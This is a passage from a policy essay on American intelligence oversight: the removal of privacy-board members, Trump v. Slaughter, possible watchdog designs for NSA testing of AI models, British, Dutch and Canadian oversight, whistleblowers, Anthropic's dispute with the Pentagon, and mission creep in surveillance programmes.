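In July the board reported on Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' communications. It found that the core of the programme was lawful and valuable, and made ten fairly modest recommendations, most of which the agencies accepted. The board also warned that some practices came close to being unconstitutional, including collecting messages that merely mentioned a target. The NSA stopped collecting those messages in 2017, but only after it had broken the court's rules on searching them.

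The board went further in 2023, when a three-member majority recommended requiring court approval for the government to see the results of most searches for information about Americans. Congress renewed Section 702 the next year without that requirement, after the tied vote in the House. The board had supplied good evidence and an argument, but it had no further influence.

### A board with one member

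On 21 January 2025, a White House official told two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days or lose their jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They refused, and the White House dismissed them. The Democratic chair, who had already planned to leave, went too, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. Hendrix (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, remarked that people might easily have missed the dismissals amid the other firings that month.

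The board needs three members for a quorum. The Record reported that without one, the board could not open or close a project, but its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing that the sole purpose of the firings was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The case went to Judge Reggie Walton, who had reprimanded the NSA over its telephone records when he sat on the FISA Court. In May 2025 he ordered the government to treat both men as members. The statute does not say that the president needs a reason to remove board members, but Walton held that Congress had implied this requirement by designing an independent board.

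The Justice Department told the appeals court that Congress would hardly have protected board members from removal without clearly saying so, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Three appeals judges had already found that argument likely to succeed when they suspended Walton's ruling in July, in the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court then put the appeal on hold while the Supreme Court considered a bigger case about the president's power to fire officials.

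The appeal was still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. A victory would achieve less now than it would have in 2025. Felten's term has expired, and his right to stay on until he was replaced ended in January 2026. LeBlanc could serve until January 2028, but he and Williams would be one short of a quorum unless the president filled another seat.

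### Trump v. Slaughter

The bigger case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat in March 2025 because their service did not fit his priorities.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to fire anyone exercising it on his behalf. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected the leaders of independent agencies since 1935.

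Roberts also argued that if independent officials hold power, voters can't tell whom to blame for its misuse, whereas everyone can blame a president. The argument has some force for a regulator like the FTC, which publishes its rules and sues companies in open court. It is much weaker for secret surveillance, because voters can blame a president only for what they find out about, and they often find out from the kind of watchdog the president now wants to fire.

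Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had discarded more than a century of practice and left lower courts to sort out the consequences. The majority did leave much open. It identified three FTC activities as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing on behalf of the United States. But it acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and cited as an example an earlier case on powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate.

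This passage helps LeBlanc more than anything else in the opinion, because the privacy board investigates and informs. It doesn't decide his case, because the Court never ruled that Congress may protect such an office from the president. It also doesn't solve his other problem, that his board's statute contains no explicit protection.

Dealing only with the government isn't enough to protect an agency's members from being fired either. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, and the appeals court in Washington had upheld the firing of a board member. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision the day after *Slaughter*, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, but this one doesn't suggest that the justices are eager to create exceptions.

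The Supreme Court has made an exception for the Federal Reserve to the president's power to fire members of independent agencies, and sources differ on how far it goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes a companion ruling, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding the governors' protection because of the central bank's unusual history. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that Trump had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI agency could not use the historical argument under either interpretation.

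### What Congress could still build for AI

Reviving the privacy board would not be enough, because its remit covers action against terrorism and the NSA tests AI models mainly for their hacking ability. Congress would need to pass a new statute, and the watchdog's powers would largely determine how well its leaders were protected from dismissal.

| Design | Could the president fire its leaders at will? | Main limitation |
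|---|---|---|
| A regulator that makes rules for AI developers, fines them or sues them | Almost certainly | It would answer to the same president as the NSA |
| A board that investigates the NSA's testing and reports to Congress | Unsettled | It could only advise |
| A director whom a separate board must agree to dismiss | Perhaps not | The president might replace the separate board |
| An auditor who works for Congress | No | It could not give the NSA orders |
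| A court with life-tenured judges | No | It would need a suitable case or application to decide |

For the second design, Congress should specify that the president may remove members only for stated causes, given how the appeals judges treated the lack of such wording in the privacy board's statute. The restriction might still fail in court, but without it a board would probably lose before the court reached the constitutional question.

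The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (10 November 2026) gives some support to the third design. Congress had given a separate advisory board the final say over dismissing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, and the judges held that this was consistent with the president's constitutional powers even after *Slaughter*. But Trump had dismissed most of the board's members in early 2025, and with the Senate's consent he could appoint new ones more willing to approve a firing. A broadcaster is also very different from an office that inspects the NSA, and the government could still appeal.

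A watchdog with a veto over the NSA would be the hardest kind to protect, because stopping an agency's operation looks much more like executive power than reporting on it does. In the United States, a secure veto would therefore probably have to belong to judges. An auditor controlled by Congress couldn't hold a veto, since the Supreme Court held in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

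Congress should also be careful about giving a regulator strong powers on the assumption that it will stay independent. When the Supreme Court has found a limit on the president's power to remove officials unconstitutional, it has usually struck out only that limit and left the rest of the statute in force. The president would then control the regulator's powers without the independence that had made them acceptable. Congress could try writing into the statute that the powers lapse if a court strikes down the limit. The majority in *Slaughter* left room to argue about this in a later case.

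The Congressional Research Service lists other tools, including a minimum number of members for any decision and a supermajority for important ones. These rules can restrain a regulator, since it can do less when seats are empty, but they could do serious harm to a watchdog. The privacy board's quorum rule meant that the White House could halt new inquiries by removing members. A new AI board would do better to let a single member, or its senior staff, open an inquiry and publish the unclassified results.

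### Commissioners with a veto

Other democracies have tried a wide range of oversight designs. *Intelligence Oversight in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, by Bozhinovski, Chambart and colleagues, covers the intelligence ombudsmen in Finland and Lithuania and the Norwegian oversight committee, which has a permanent secretariat. Britain, the Netherlands and Canada make the most useful comparisons because each changed its system after the Snowden disclosures.

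Under Britain's "double lock", which dates from 2016, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant for interception or hacking before the warrant takes effect. The commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, considers whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose decision is final. In an emergency, a warrant can take effect before approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

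The same office inspects the agencies afterwards. In its early years it had about 70 people, including some 15 judges, almost 50 officials and a panel of scientific advisers. Having judges and inspectors in one office is valuable because the judges can use what the inspectors find in an agency's systems to decide whether to believe its next application.

The veto still took a long time to work in the case of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 had been storing intercepted data in systems where it could not be sure of deleting material on time or controlling who copied it. Judges kept approving warrants on the assumption that MI5 was handling the data lawfully. Some MI5 staff had known about the problems for years before the agency told the commissioner in early 2019. Inspectors then visited MI5, and the commissioner demanded extra assurances before his colleagues would approve more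 warrants. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully from 2014 to 2019. The veto gave the commissioner leverage once he knew the facts, but it did not stop MI5 from withholding them.

The Netherlands gave more technical expertise to the board that reviews surveillance in advance. Since 2018, this three-member board, known by its Dutch initials, TIB, has examined ministers' permissions for hacking, interception and other intrusive methods. At least two members must be experienced judges, and the third has been a technical expert. A permission lapses if the board finds it unlawful. A second body, the CTIVD, inspects operations later.

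The intelligence services soon complained that TIB was too strict and too slow. They had a reasonable point about hacking, because a foreign hacker can switch servers within hours and the Dutch services might need fresh approval to follow. The government proposed a temporary law for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. The law would replace some of TIB's checks before an operation with checks by the CTIVD during it. Bert Hubert, TIB's technical member, resigned in protest in 2022, objecting that nobody independent would assess the technical risks of a hacking operation before it began.

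The law took effect in July 2024 and expires after four years. It weakened TIB but gave the CTIVD a new power to stop operations. Ministers can now appeal both bodies' decisions to the country's highest administrative court. Whether the public lost protection depends on how well the CTIVD can monitor operations in real time, which takes more engineers than reviewing applications does.

Canada's main problem was that each reviewer covered a single agency, so if the intelligence service passed information to the police, the service's reviewer could not follow it. In 2006, an official inquiry recommended fixing this, after Canadian police had given American officials misleading information about Maher Arar, whom the United States then sent to Syria, where he was tortured. In 2019, Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine national-security work in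 any federal department. It has about 80 staff and can see almost everything except cabinet secrets. Its recommendations are not binding, but a separate Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve some ministerial authorisations before they take effect.

The review agency has had trouble with access too. It complained publicly that Canada's signals-intelligence service would not let it search the service's systems directly and instead had its own employees retrieve the files.

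Canada's design would suit American AI testing fairly well, because the main agencies involved in Executive Order 14409 fall under different inspectors general. If the NSA gave a company's model to another department, no single inspector general could easily track it across both agencies.

### Which protections held

The American protections that depended on the president's restraint failed within a week of his return to office in January 2025. None of the dismissed inspectors or board members kept their posts, despite rules on fixed terms, party balance and notifying Congress. Funding was another weak point. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates the inspectors general, and several inspectors general's public websites went offline.

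Britain's commissioners look much safer than the officials Trump was able to dismiss by email. A prime minister can remove one mid-term only on narrow grounds, such as a prison sentence, or if both Houses of Parliament vote for it after a public debate. No prime minister has tried, so the rule is untested. Terms last only three years, so a government could also wait and decline to reappoint someone troublesome.

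The Dutch board lost some of its power despite its legal protections. Ministers had to persuade parliament, answer Hubert's objections in public and accept a new power for the CTIVD in exchange, and the change was limited to four years.

In the United States, career staff and published findings lasted best. Judges, legislators and lawyers can still consult Horowitz's audits and the privacy board's 2014 reports, whoever now holds his post or sits on the board. An AI watchdog that saved all its findings for a final report could easily leave no public record if the president fired its members first. Publishing unclassified findings every few months would avoid that.

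## Whistleblowers, the press and companies that refuse

Inspectors, judges and committee members usually learn about secret programmes under rules that forbid them to tell anyone. The public has often found out only because somebody illegally gave documents to a newspaper. Companies have also occasionally been able to obstruct agencies, because they run the networks that agencies want to search and now build the AI models that agencies want to use.

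### The burglary in Media

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and left with more than 1,000 documents. They suspected that the FBI was spying on protesters and wanted proof. They mailed copies to newspapers and to two members of Congress, both of whom gave theirs to the FBI. Attorney General John Mitchell asked the *Washington Post* not to publish, saying that disclosure could endanger lives. The paper ran its first story on 24 March.

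One document urged agents to interview more dissenters because this would "enhance the paranoia" and suggest that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant, and got the first files in December 1973. COINTELPRO was the FBI's name for secret programmes, begun in 1956, to disrupt political groups. Agents forged letters, stirred up quarrels and tried to get people sacked. The Church Committee later documented much of the rest, including an anonymous letter sent to Martin Luther King, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

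Over fifteen years, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had told President Eisenhower's cabinet, several attorneys general and a House subcommittee about a campaign against the Communist Party, but only in general terms, and they had not stopped it. Hoover closed the programmes seven weeks after the burglary because he feared further exposure.

The FBI assigned about 200 agents to the case and never charged anyone. Several of the burglars came forward in 2014, long after the deadline for prosecuting them. No evidence has emerged of the deaths Mitchell warned about. But the burglars could not have known what they would find, and a break-in at another office might have exposed informants inside a criminal gang.

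### What the Snowden disclosures added

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, gave journalists a huge number of secret files in 2013. His best-known revelation was the collection of Americans' telephone records. Far more officials, including the FISA Court's judges, had known about this program than had ever known about COINTELPRO. The Justice Department had written a secret paper about the program for legislators, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with other members, so representatives elected the previous autumn voted to renew the law without having seen the paper.

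Senator Ron Wyden knew about the programme and objected to it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "not wittingly." Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so without revealing a secret.

Publication three months later led to the ACLU's lawsuit and let legislators who disliked the programme discuss it with voters. Snowden had made it much harder for Congress and the courts to leave their existing powers unused.

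Prosecutors charged Edward Snowden with theft and with two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917. Courts have not let defendants charged under that law argue that a disclosure served the public. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and became a citizen in 2022.

Snowden and the government still disagree about how much harm his leaks did. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016 that he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and had done tremendous harm. Snowden says that he gave documents only to journalists, asked them to hold back anything dangerous, and took none to Russia. The government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to measure the harm, but the leaks probably did some. The stories also described the hacking of Chinese networks, which is the kind of work intelligence services exist to do. Snowden would be much easier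 to defend if he had released only the files on domestic surveillance.

### Where a lawful complaint can stop

Snowden's critics say he should have used official channels. Under a 1998 law, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general decides it is not credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

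This route would have done little about the telephone records, since the committees already knew about them. It also looked risky. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, had helped a Pentagon inspector general investigate a wasteful agency project before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Their case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden has cited Drake's treatment as a reason for going to the press.

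On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer used the procedure to report that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, then a likely election opponent. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. Maguire had until 2 September to forward it, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's lawyers advised that he did not have to forward it, because it was about the president's diplomacy and not an intelligence activity, and so was not an "urgent concern".

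Atkinson then told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents. The House committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, issued a subpoena, and newspapers began to report the complaint's substance. The administration gave Congress the complaint on 25 September, and the House impeached Trump in December. The Senate acquitted him, and two months later he dismissed Atkinson.

The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson revealed its existence and Schiff's party controlled the House. A chairman loyal to the president might not have pursued it. Congress closed one gap in 2022 by giving inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. Without that change, government lawyers could argue that testing an American company's AI model is not an intelligence activity either. The change does not protect inspectors general from being fired, as the dismissals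 of January 2025 showed.

### Companies that fight orders

A company that receives a surveillance order knows about it, unlike nearly everyone whose data the company holds, and can usually get a court to hear its objections. When Yahoo challenged government demands for its users' messages in 2007, the surveillance courts accepted that it could defend its users' constitutional rights, so it avoided the standing problem that defeated Amnesty International.

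The government showed the judges classified material that Yahoo's lawyers could not see, and asked for a fine of $250,000 a day that would double each week. Yahoo complied in May 2008 and lost its appeal in August. The appeal court published a censored opinion that did not name the company, so Yahoo's users did not learn that it had resisted until 2013, after Snowden's disclosures. Other companies may have concluded that resistance was expensive and would earn them no credit.

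Companies can resist a government demand more easily when it is public. In 2016 the FBI got a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The order was public, so Apple could argue its case to customers as well as to the judge. The FBI dropped the demand after paying someone else to open the phone.

Many companies publish transparency reports that count government demands for user data. By law, they can report national-security orders only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a reader can't tell whether a company received three orders or 400. Twitter spent almost ten years in court trying to publish exact figures and lost. The reports would also omit much of what the NSA has reportedly been asking of AI companies, such as pausing research, because they cover only demands for user data.

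Government contracts can make companies more compliant. After the September 2001 attacks, the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records without a court order, while larger rivals cooperated. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had withheld contracts because Qwest had refused an earlier request. Nobody has confirmed this claim, which he made while defending himself against insider-trading charges. A jury convicted him of insider trading. An AI company has since had a similar but much more public dispute with the government.

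### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Department of War on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law had not anticipated.

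On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused in a public statement. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

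Anthropic's contractual restrictions would have been a weak check on surveillance even if the department had accepted them. Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it. Anthropic could object in advance, but would probably have learned of a violation only from someone inside the department.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Some of her evidence was awkward for the department. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the security case against Anthropic, told Amodei by email the day after the formal designation that "we are very close here" on a contract. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to explain its refusal but does not entitle it to a contract. She wrote that the department was "undisputedly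 free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different law, and a divided D.C. Circuit left that designation in place on 25 September 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Writing for the court, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

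The two laws define the risk differently. Lin's case depended on whether an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the law before Katsas covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also wasn't persuaded by Anthropic's inability to alter a model already in use, because the department would need new versions, which Anthropic would train.

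Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry seems justified, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to most of them.

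Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, made the opposing case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military technology keeping control over lawful uses of it. He has a point about who should decide, since nobody elected Amodei, and he could drop the restrictions next year without explaining himself to the public. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when government lawyers interpret surveillance law in secret, as they did with the telephone records.

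The dispute led more than a hundred businesses to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges described the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company and did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

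On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

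For now, an AI company can refuse to help with surveillance and say why, but the government can shut it out of military supply chains for refusing. One company's refusal may not prevent the surveillance. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Anthropic kept some bargaining power only because the government wanted its next model. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun using Mythos by April.

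Both cases concern what the government may buy, so neither ruling decides whether officials could force a company to submit a model for testing or stop its research. But a company that sells to the Pentagon has now seen what can happen to a company that refuses publicly, and will probably keep that in mind when the NSA makes an informal request.

### Do scattered checks add up?

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that the American security state faces more scrutiny than critics admit. In 2003 and 2004 he ran the Justice Department office that advises the president on the law, and he refused to approve part of President Bush's warrantless surveillance. In his account, reporters, inspectors general, judges, campaign groups and government lawyers all watch the presidency and pass one another information, so no single overseer has to be very good.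 A leak, for example, prompts a lawsuit, which produces documents that give a committee something to investigate.

Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, was much gloomier in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argued that several hundred senior managers in the military, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies make most security policy. Presidents, legislators and judges keep up the appearance of control, but they lack the time and expertise to overrule the managers, and they fear being blamed if an attack follows. This would explain why President Obama kept so many of the policies he had criticised under Bush.

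Glennon's theory fits the years before a disclosure fairly well. COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years under elected officials who knew something about it. Judges had approved the telephone programme and Congress had received briefings on it, and the NSA was still running it without the public's knowledge when Goldsmith published his optimistic book.

Goldsmith explains better what happened next. In both cases, publication led to lawsuits and inquiries, which led to real changes in the law, as he describes. But this process often starts with a crime. If the burglars had not broken in, or the NSA had watched its contractors more closely, the lawsuits and inquiries might never have happened. The reforms were also limited, as Congress ended the telephone programme but left Section 702 largely intact.

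Events since 2025 complicate both Glennon's and Goldsmith's arguments. Glennon worried that elected leaders had too little control over the security agencies, but a president who wants control has plenty. The campaign against Anthropic came from an elected president and his appointee while lower-ranking officials were still negotiating. The same president dismissed the inspectors and emptied the privacy board, removing several of the watchers on whom Goldsmith relied.

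### Who may report the monitor?

People who propose limits on AI expect a lot from whistleblowers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work and could check claims about models, development practices and chip production. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also relies on whistleblowers to help find hidden chips and forbidden research.

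The version of that treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes into more detail. It would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the treaty body or a member state credible information about a violation, such as an undeclared data centre. It would also protect relatives at risk. Governments could not prosecute or dismiss such people, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them.

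These are generous terms for an engineer who reports her laboratory to the monitors. They offer much less to an intelligence analyst who finds that the monitors are using inspection data to steal a company's designs or follow a politician. Unless the abuse also breaks the treaty, his report falls outside the protection. He would have to rely on national law, which already treats the two of them very differently:

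| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety employee at a frontier AI company in California | A catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI safety law | The state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | The employer may not retaliate, and the employee can sue |
| An NSA employee or contractor | Abuse inside the NSA | An inspector general or the intelligence committees | Retaliation is illegal, but the executive branch itself handles most complaints about it |
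| An NSA employee or contractor | The same abuse, with classified evidence | A journalist | None, and prosecution is likely |
| An AI company's employee | The NSA's misuse of the company's model | Congress or a journalist | Uncertain, with a risk of prosecution if the evidence is classified |

The Californian law took effect in January 2026 and covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. It allows reports to a federal authority, so it would presumably protect an employee who reported her employer to the NSA, but it was not designed for complaints about the NSA itself.

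That employee's position could soon get worse. The NSA may require security clearances for cryptographic work, and these bring a lifelong duty of secrecy. A researcher who can now complain publicly that the agency has halted her project might then need its permission to mention it.

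## How surveillance powers spread to new purposes

Many of the abuses that leakers and inspectors exposed began with a purpose most people would have accepted. Mission creep is the use of a power or data for purposes beyond the original one, and it can happen in at least five ways. An emergency power can outlast the emergency, or one agency can use its access on behalf of others. Officials can read their mandate more broadly than legislators expected, or find new uses for data they already hold. A legislature can also add new kinds of target, which is lawful but still puts more people under surveillance.

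### A wartime power that lasted thirty years

During the Second World War, American military censors had access to telegrams entering or leaving the country. In August 1945, the Army asked the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies because it wanted the coded messages of foreign governments. The companies feared prosecution. Two successive Defense Secretaries gave them assurances, in 1947 and 1949, after which the companies apparently stopped asking for more.

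When the NSA was created in 1952, it inherited the arrangement, code-named SHAMROCK, which no court had approved. In the 1960s the companies began supplying telegrams on magnetic tape instead of paper, which let the agency's computers search for a person's name as easily as an embassy's. By the early 1970s NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

The arrangement had no end date, so nobody had to argue for continuing it. The Defense Secretary ended it in May 1975, after the Church Committee had begun investigating.

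### A watch list open to other agencies

From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA names of Americans to look for in the international messages it collected. The FBI wanted to know who was dealing with Cuba. After President Kennedy's assassination, the Secret Service added people who might threaten his successor. In October 1967 the Army asked for signs that foreign governments were influencing anti-war and black-power groups, and the NSA, which existed to spy on foreigners, was soon reporting on domestic dissent.

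The NSA gave this work the code name MINARET in 1969. Between 1967 and 1973, its watch lists included about 1,200 Americans, among them Martin Luther King and Muhammad Ali, plus about 450 others whom the federal drugs bureau suspected of trafficking. Some of the messages the NSA collected came from SHAMROCK.

Other agencies could get information from the NSA that their own rules barred them from collecting. The drugs bureau, for instance, asked for its help intercepting telephone calls that the bureau did not think it could lawfully tap itself. The NSA left its name off the resulting reports, and an internal NSA history later called the operation "disreputable if not outright illegal".

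In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a bombing, that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds. The next year, Attorney General Elliot Richardson thought the NSA's secret MINARET watch list might conflict with that ruling, and he told the agency to stop supplying the FBI and the Secret Service with information from it. This ended the programme before the public had heard of it.

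### Dog fouling and school places

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by public bodies. Local councils could use it, although people tended to associate it with terrorism and organised crime. A council's own managers could authorise staff to follow someone secretly to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder. Letting a dog foul the pavement is an offence, so some councils used the Act against dog owners.

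In 2008, council officials in Poole, England, spent about three weeks following Jenny Paton, her partner and their children to check whether the family lived in the catchment area of a popular school. The family did live there. Paton learned of the surveillance from the council and complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that the council had acted unlawfully.

Parliament made a broader change in 2012, and councils in England and Wales now need a magistrate's approval for surveillance under the Act. The suspected offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, though selling alcohol or tobacco to children is an exception. Dog fouling brings only a fine, so a magistrate cannot approve surveillance for it. A council can still watch someone without using the Act, but it then loses the Act's legal protection if the person sues.

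### New searches of old data

The NSA collects foreigners' messages under Section 702 to learn about foreign threats. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of the targets, and its agents can search them for information about Americans. Officials stress that a search collects nothing new, but in 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that the FBI had used the data "essentially as a search engine for routine use" (quoted in the Brennan Center's *PCLOB Report on FISA Section 702*, 2023).

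The FISA Court documented in an April 2022 opinion, unsealed in 2023, that the FBI had misused the database 278,000 times (McBrien 2023). Agents had looked up crime victims, people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the attack on the US Capitol. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. In several cases, analysts did not know precisely what they were searching for, according to Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*. Other improper searches concerned members of Congress and journalists (Brennan Center, *FISA Section 702*, 2026).

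Some of this was carelessness. Until the summer of 2021, the FBI's search system included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out, so an agent checking a name for an ordinary reason could search foreign intelligence by accident. The FBI then made agents opt in, and stricter rules followed. The annual counts below come from The Record and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The account of the reforms comes from PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

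| Year | Reported FBI searches for Americans | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Agents must opt in, and lawyers approve batches of 100 or more searches |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures need advance approval |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Agents must write a justification first, and lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires advance approval of every search for an American and bans most searches for evidence of ordinary crime |
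| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

The drop in searches after 2021 overstates how much the FBI changed its habits. According to PCLOB, one user ran almost all of the searches in the first half of that year, in a few huge batches meant to find possible American victims of a Russian hacking campaign. The later fall is better evidence of a change.

### Adding drug traffickers

The 2024 law that restricted the FBI also widened Section 702 by adding international drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect foreign intelligence.

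The FISA Court rejected the first version of the NSA's and CIA's procedures in February 2025 because it thought they ignored the requirement that information about an American be necessary for protecting the country against drug traffickers. The court expected the new collection to pick up a lot of information about Americans' drug crimes that prosecutors might find useful but that did not meet this requirement. The agencies rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them in April. The FBI generally receives the collected material only after the NSA or CIA has filtered it. The procedures set stricter conditions for passing on evidence of crimes that is not also foreign intelligence. The government said these conditions would help keep the collection from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control".

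The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had already told Congress in March that Section 702 contributed to 90% of the agency's successful seizures of synthetic drugs. The drugs category was not yet in use, so that information must have come from the older categories. The new category may therefore have formalized an existing use as much as it created a new one.

### Which controls reduced the searches

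Prior approval seems to have worked best. Between 2019 and 2021, reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper FBI searches to batch searches, in which an agent searches for many names under one justification. Since lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, reviewers have found only a few improper batch searches, even though agents have been running more batches.

Britain's six-month rule and the American ban on most searches for ordinary crime each rule out a whole class of uses. Because nobody has to weigh each case, a persuasive official has less room to argue. The American ban has exceptions, including one for searches for evidence that prosecutors must disclose to a defendant. According to ODNI, the FBI ran 1,081 crime-only searches under that exception in 2025, up from 113 the year before. Disclosure can help defendants, so the increase isn't obviously bad.

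Other controls produced little besides records. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of ordinary crime. By September 2023 it had never asked for one, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. The FISA Court criticised the FBI's searches for years but kept renewing the programme. Even advance approval does not always keep the number of searches down. Searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and their organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied why.

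Audits now cover every search that the FBI identifies as a search for an American. They found that 98.66% of these searches followed the rules in the first year of the new law. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that widespread misuse had stopped, but Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) noted that the inspector general could not say that the problems were "entirely in the past".

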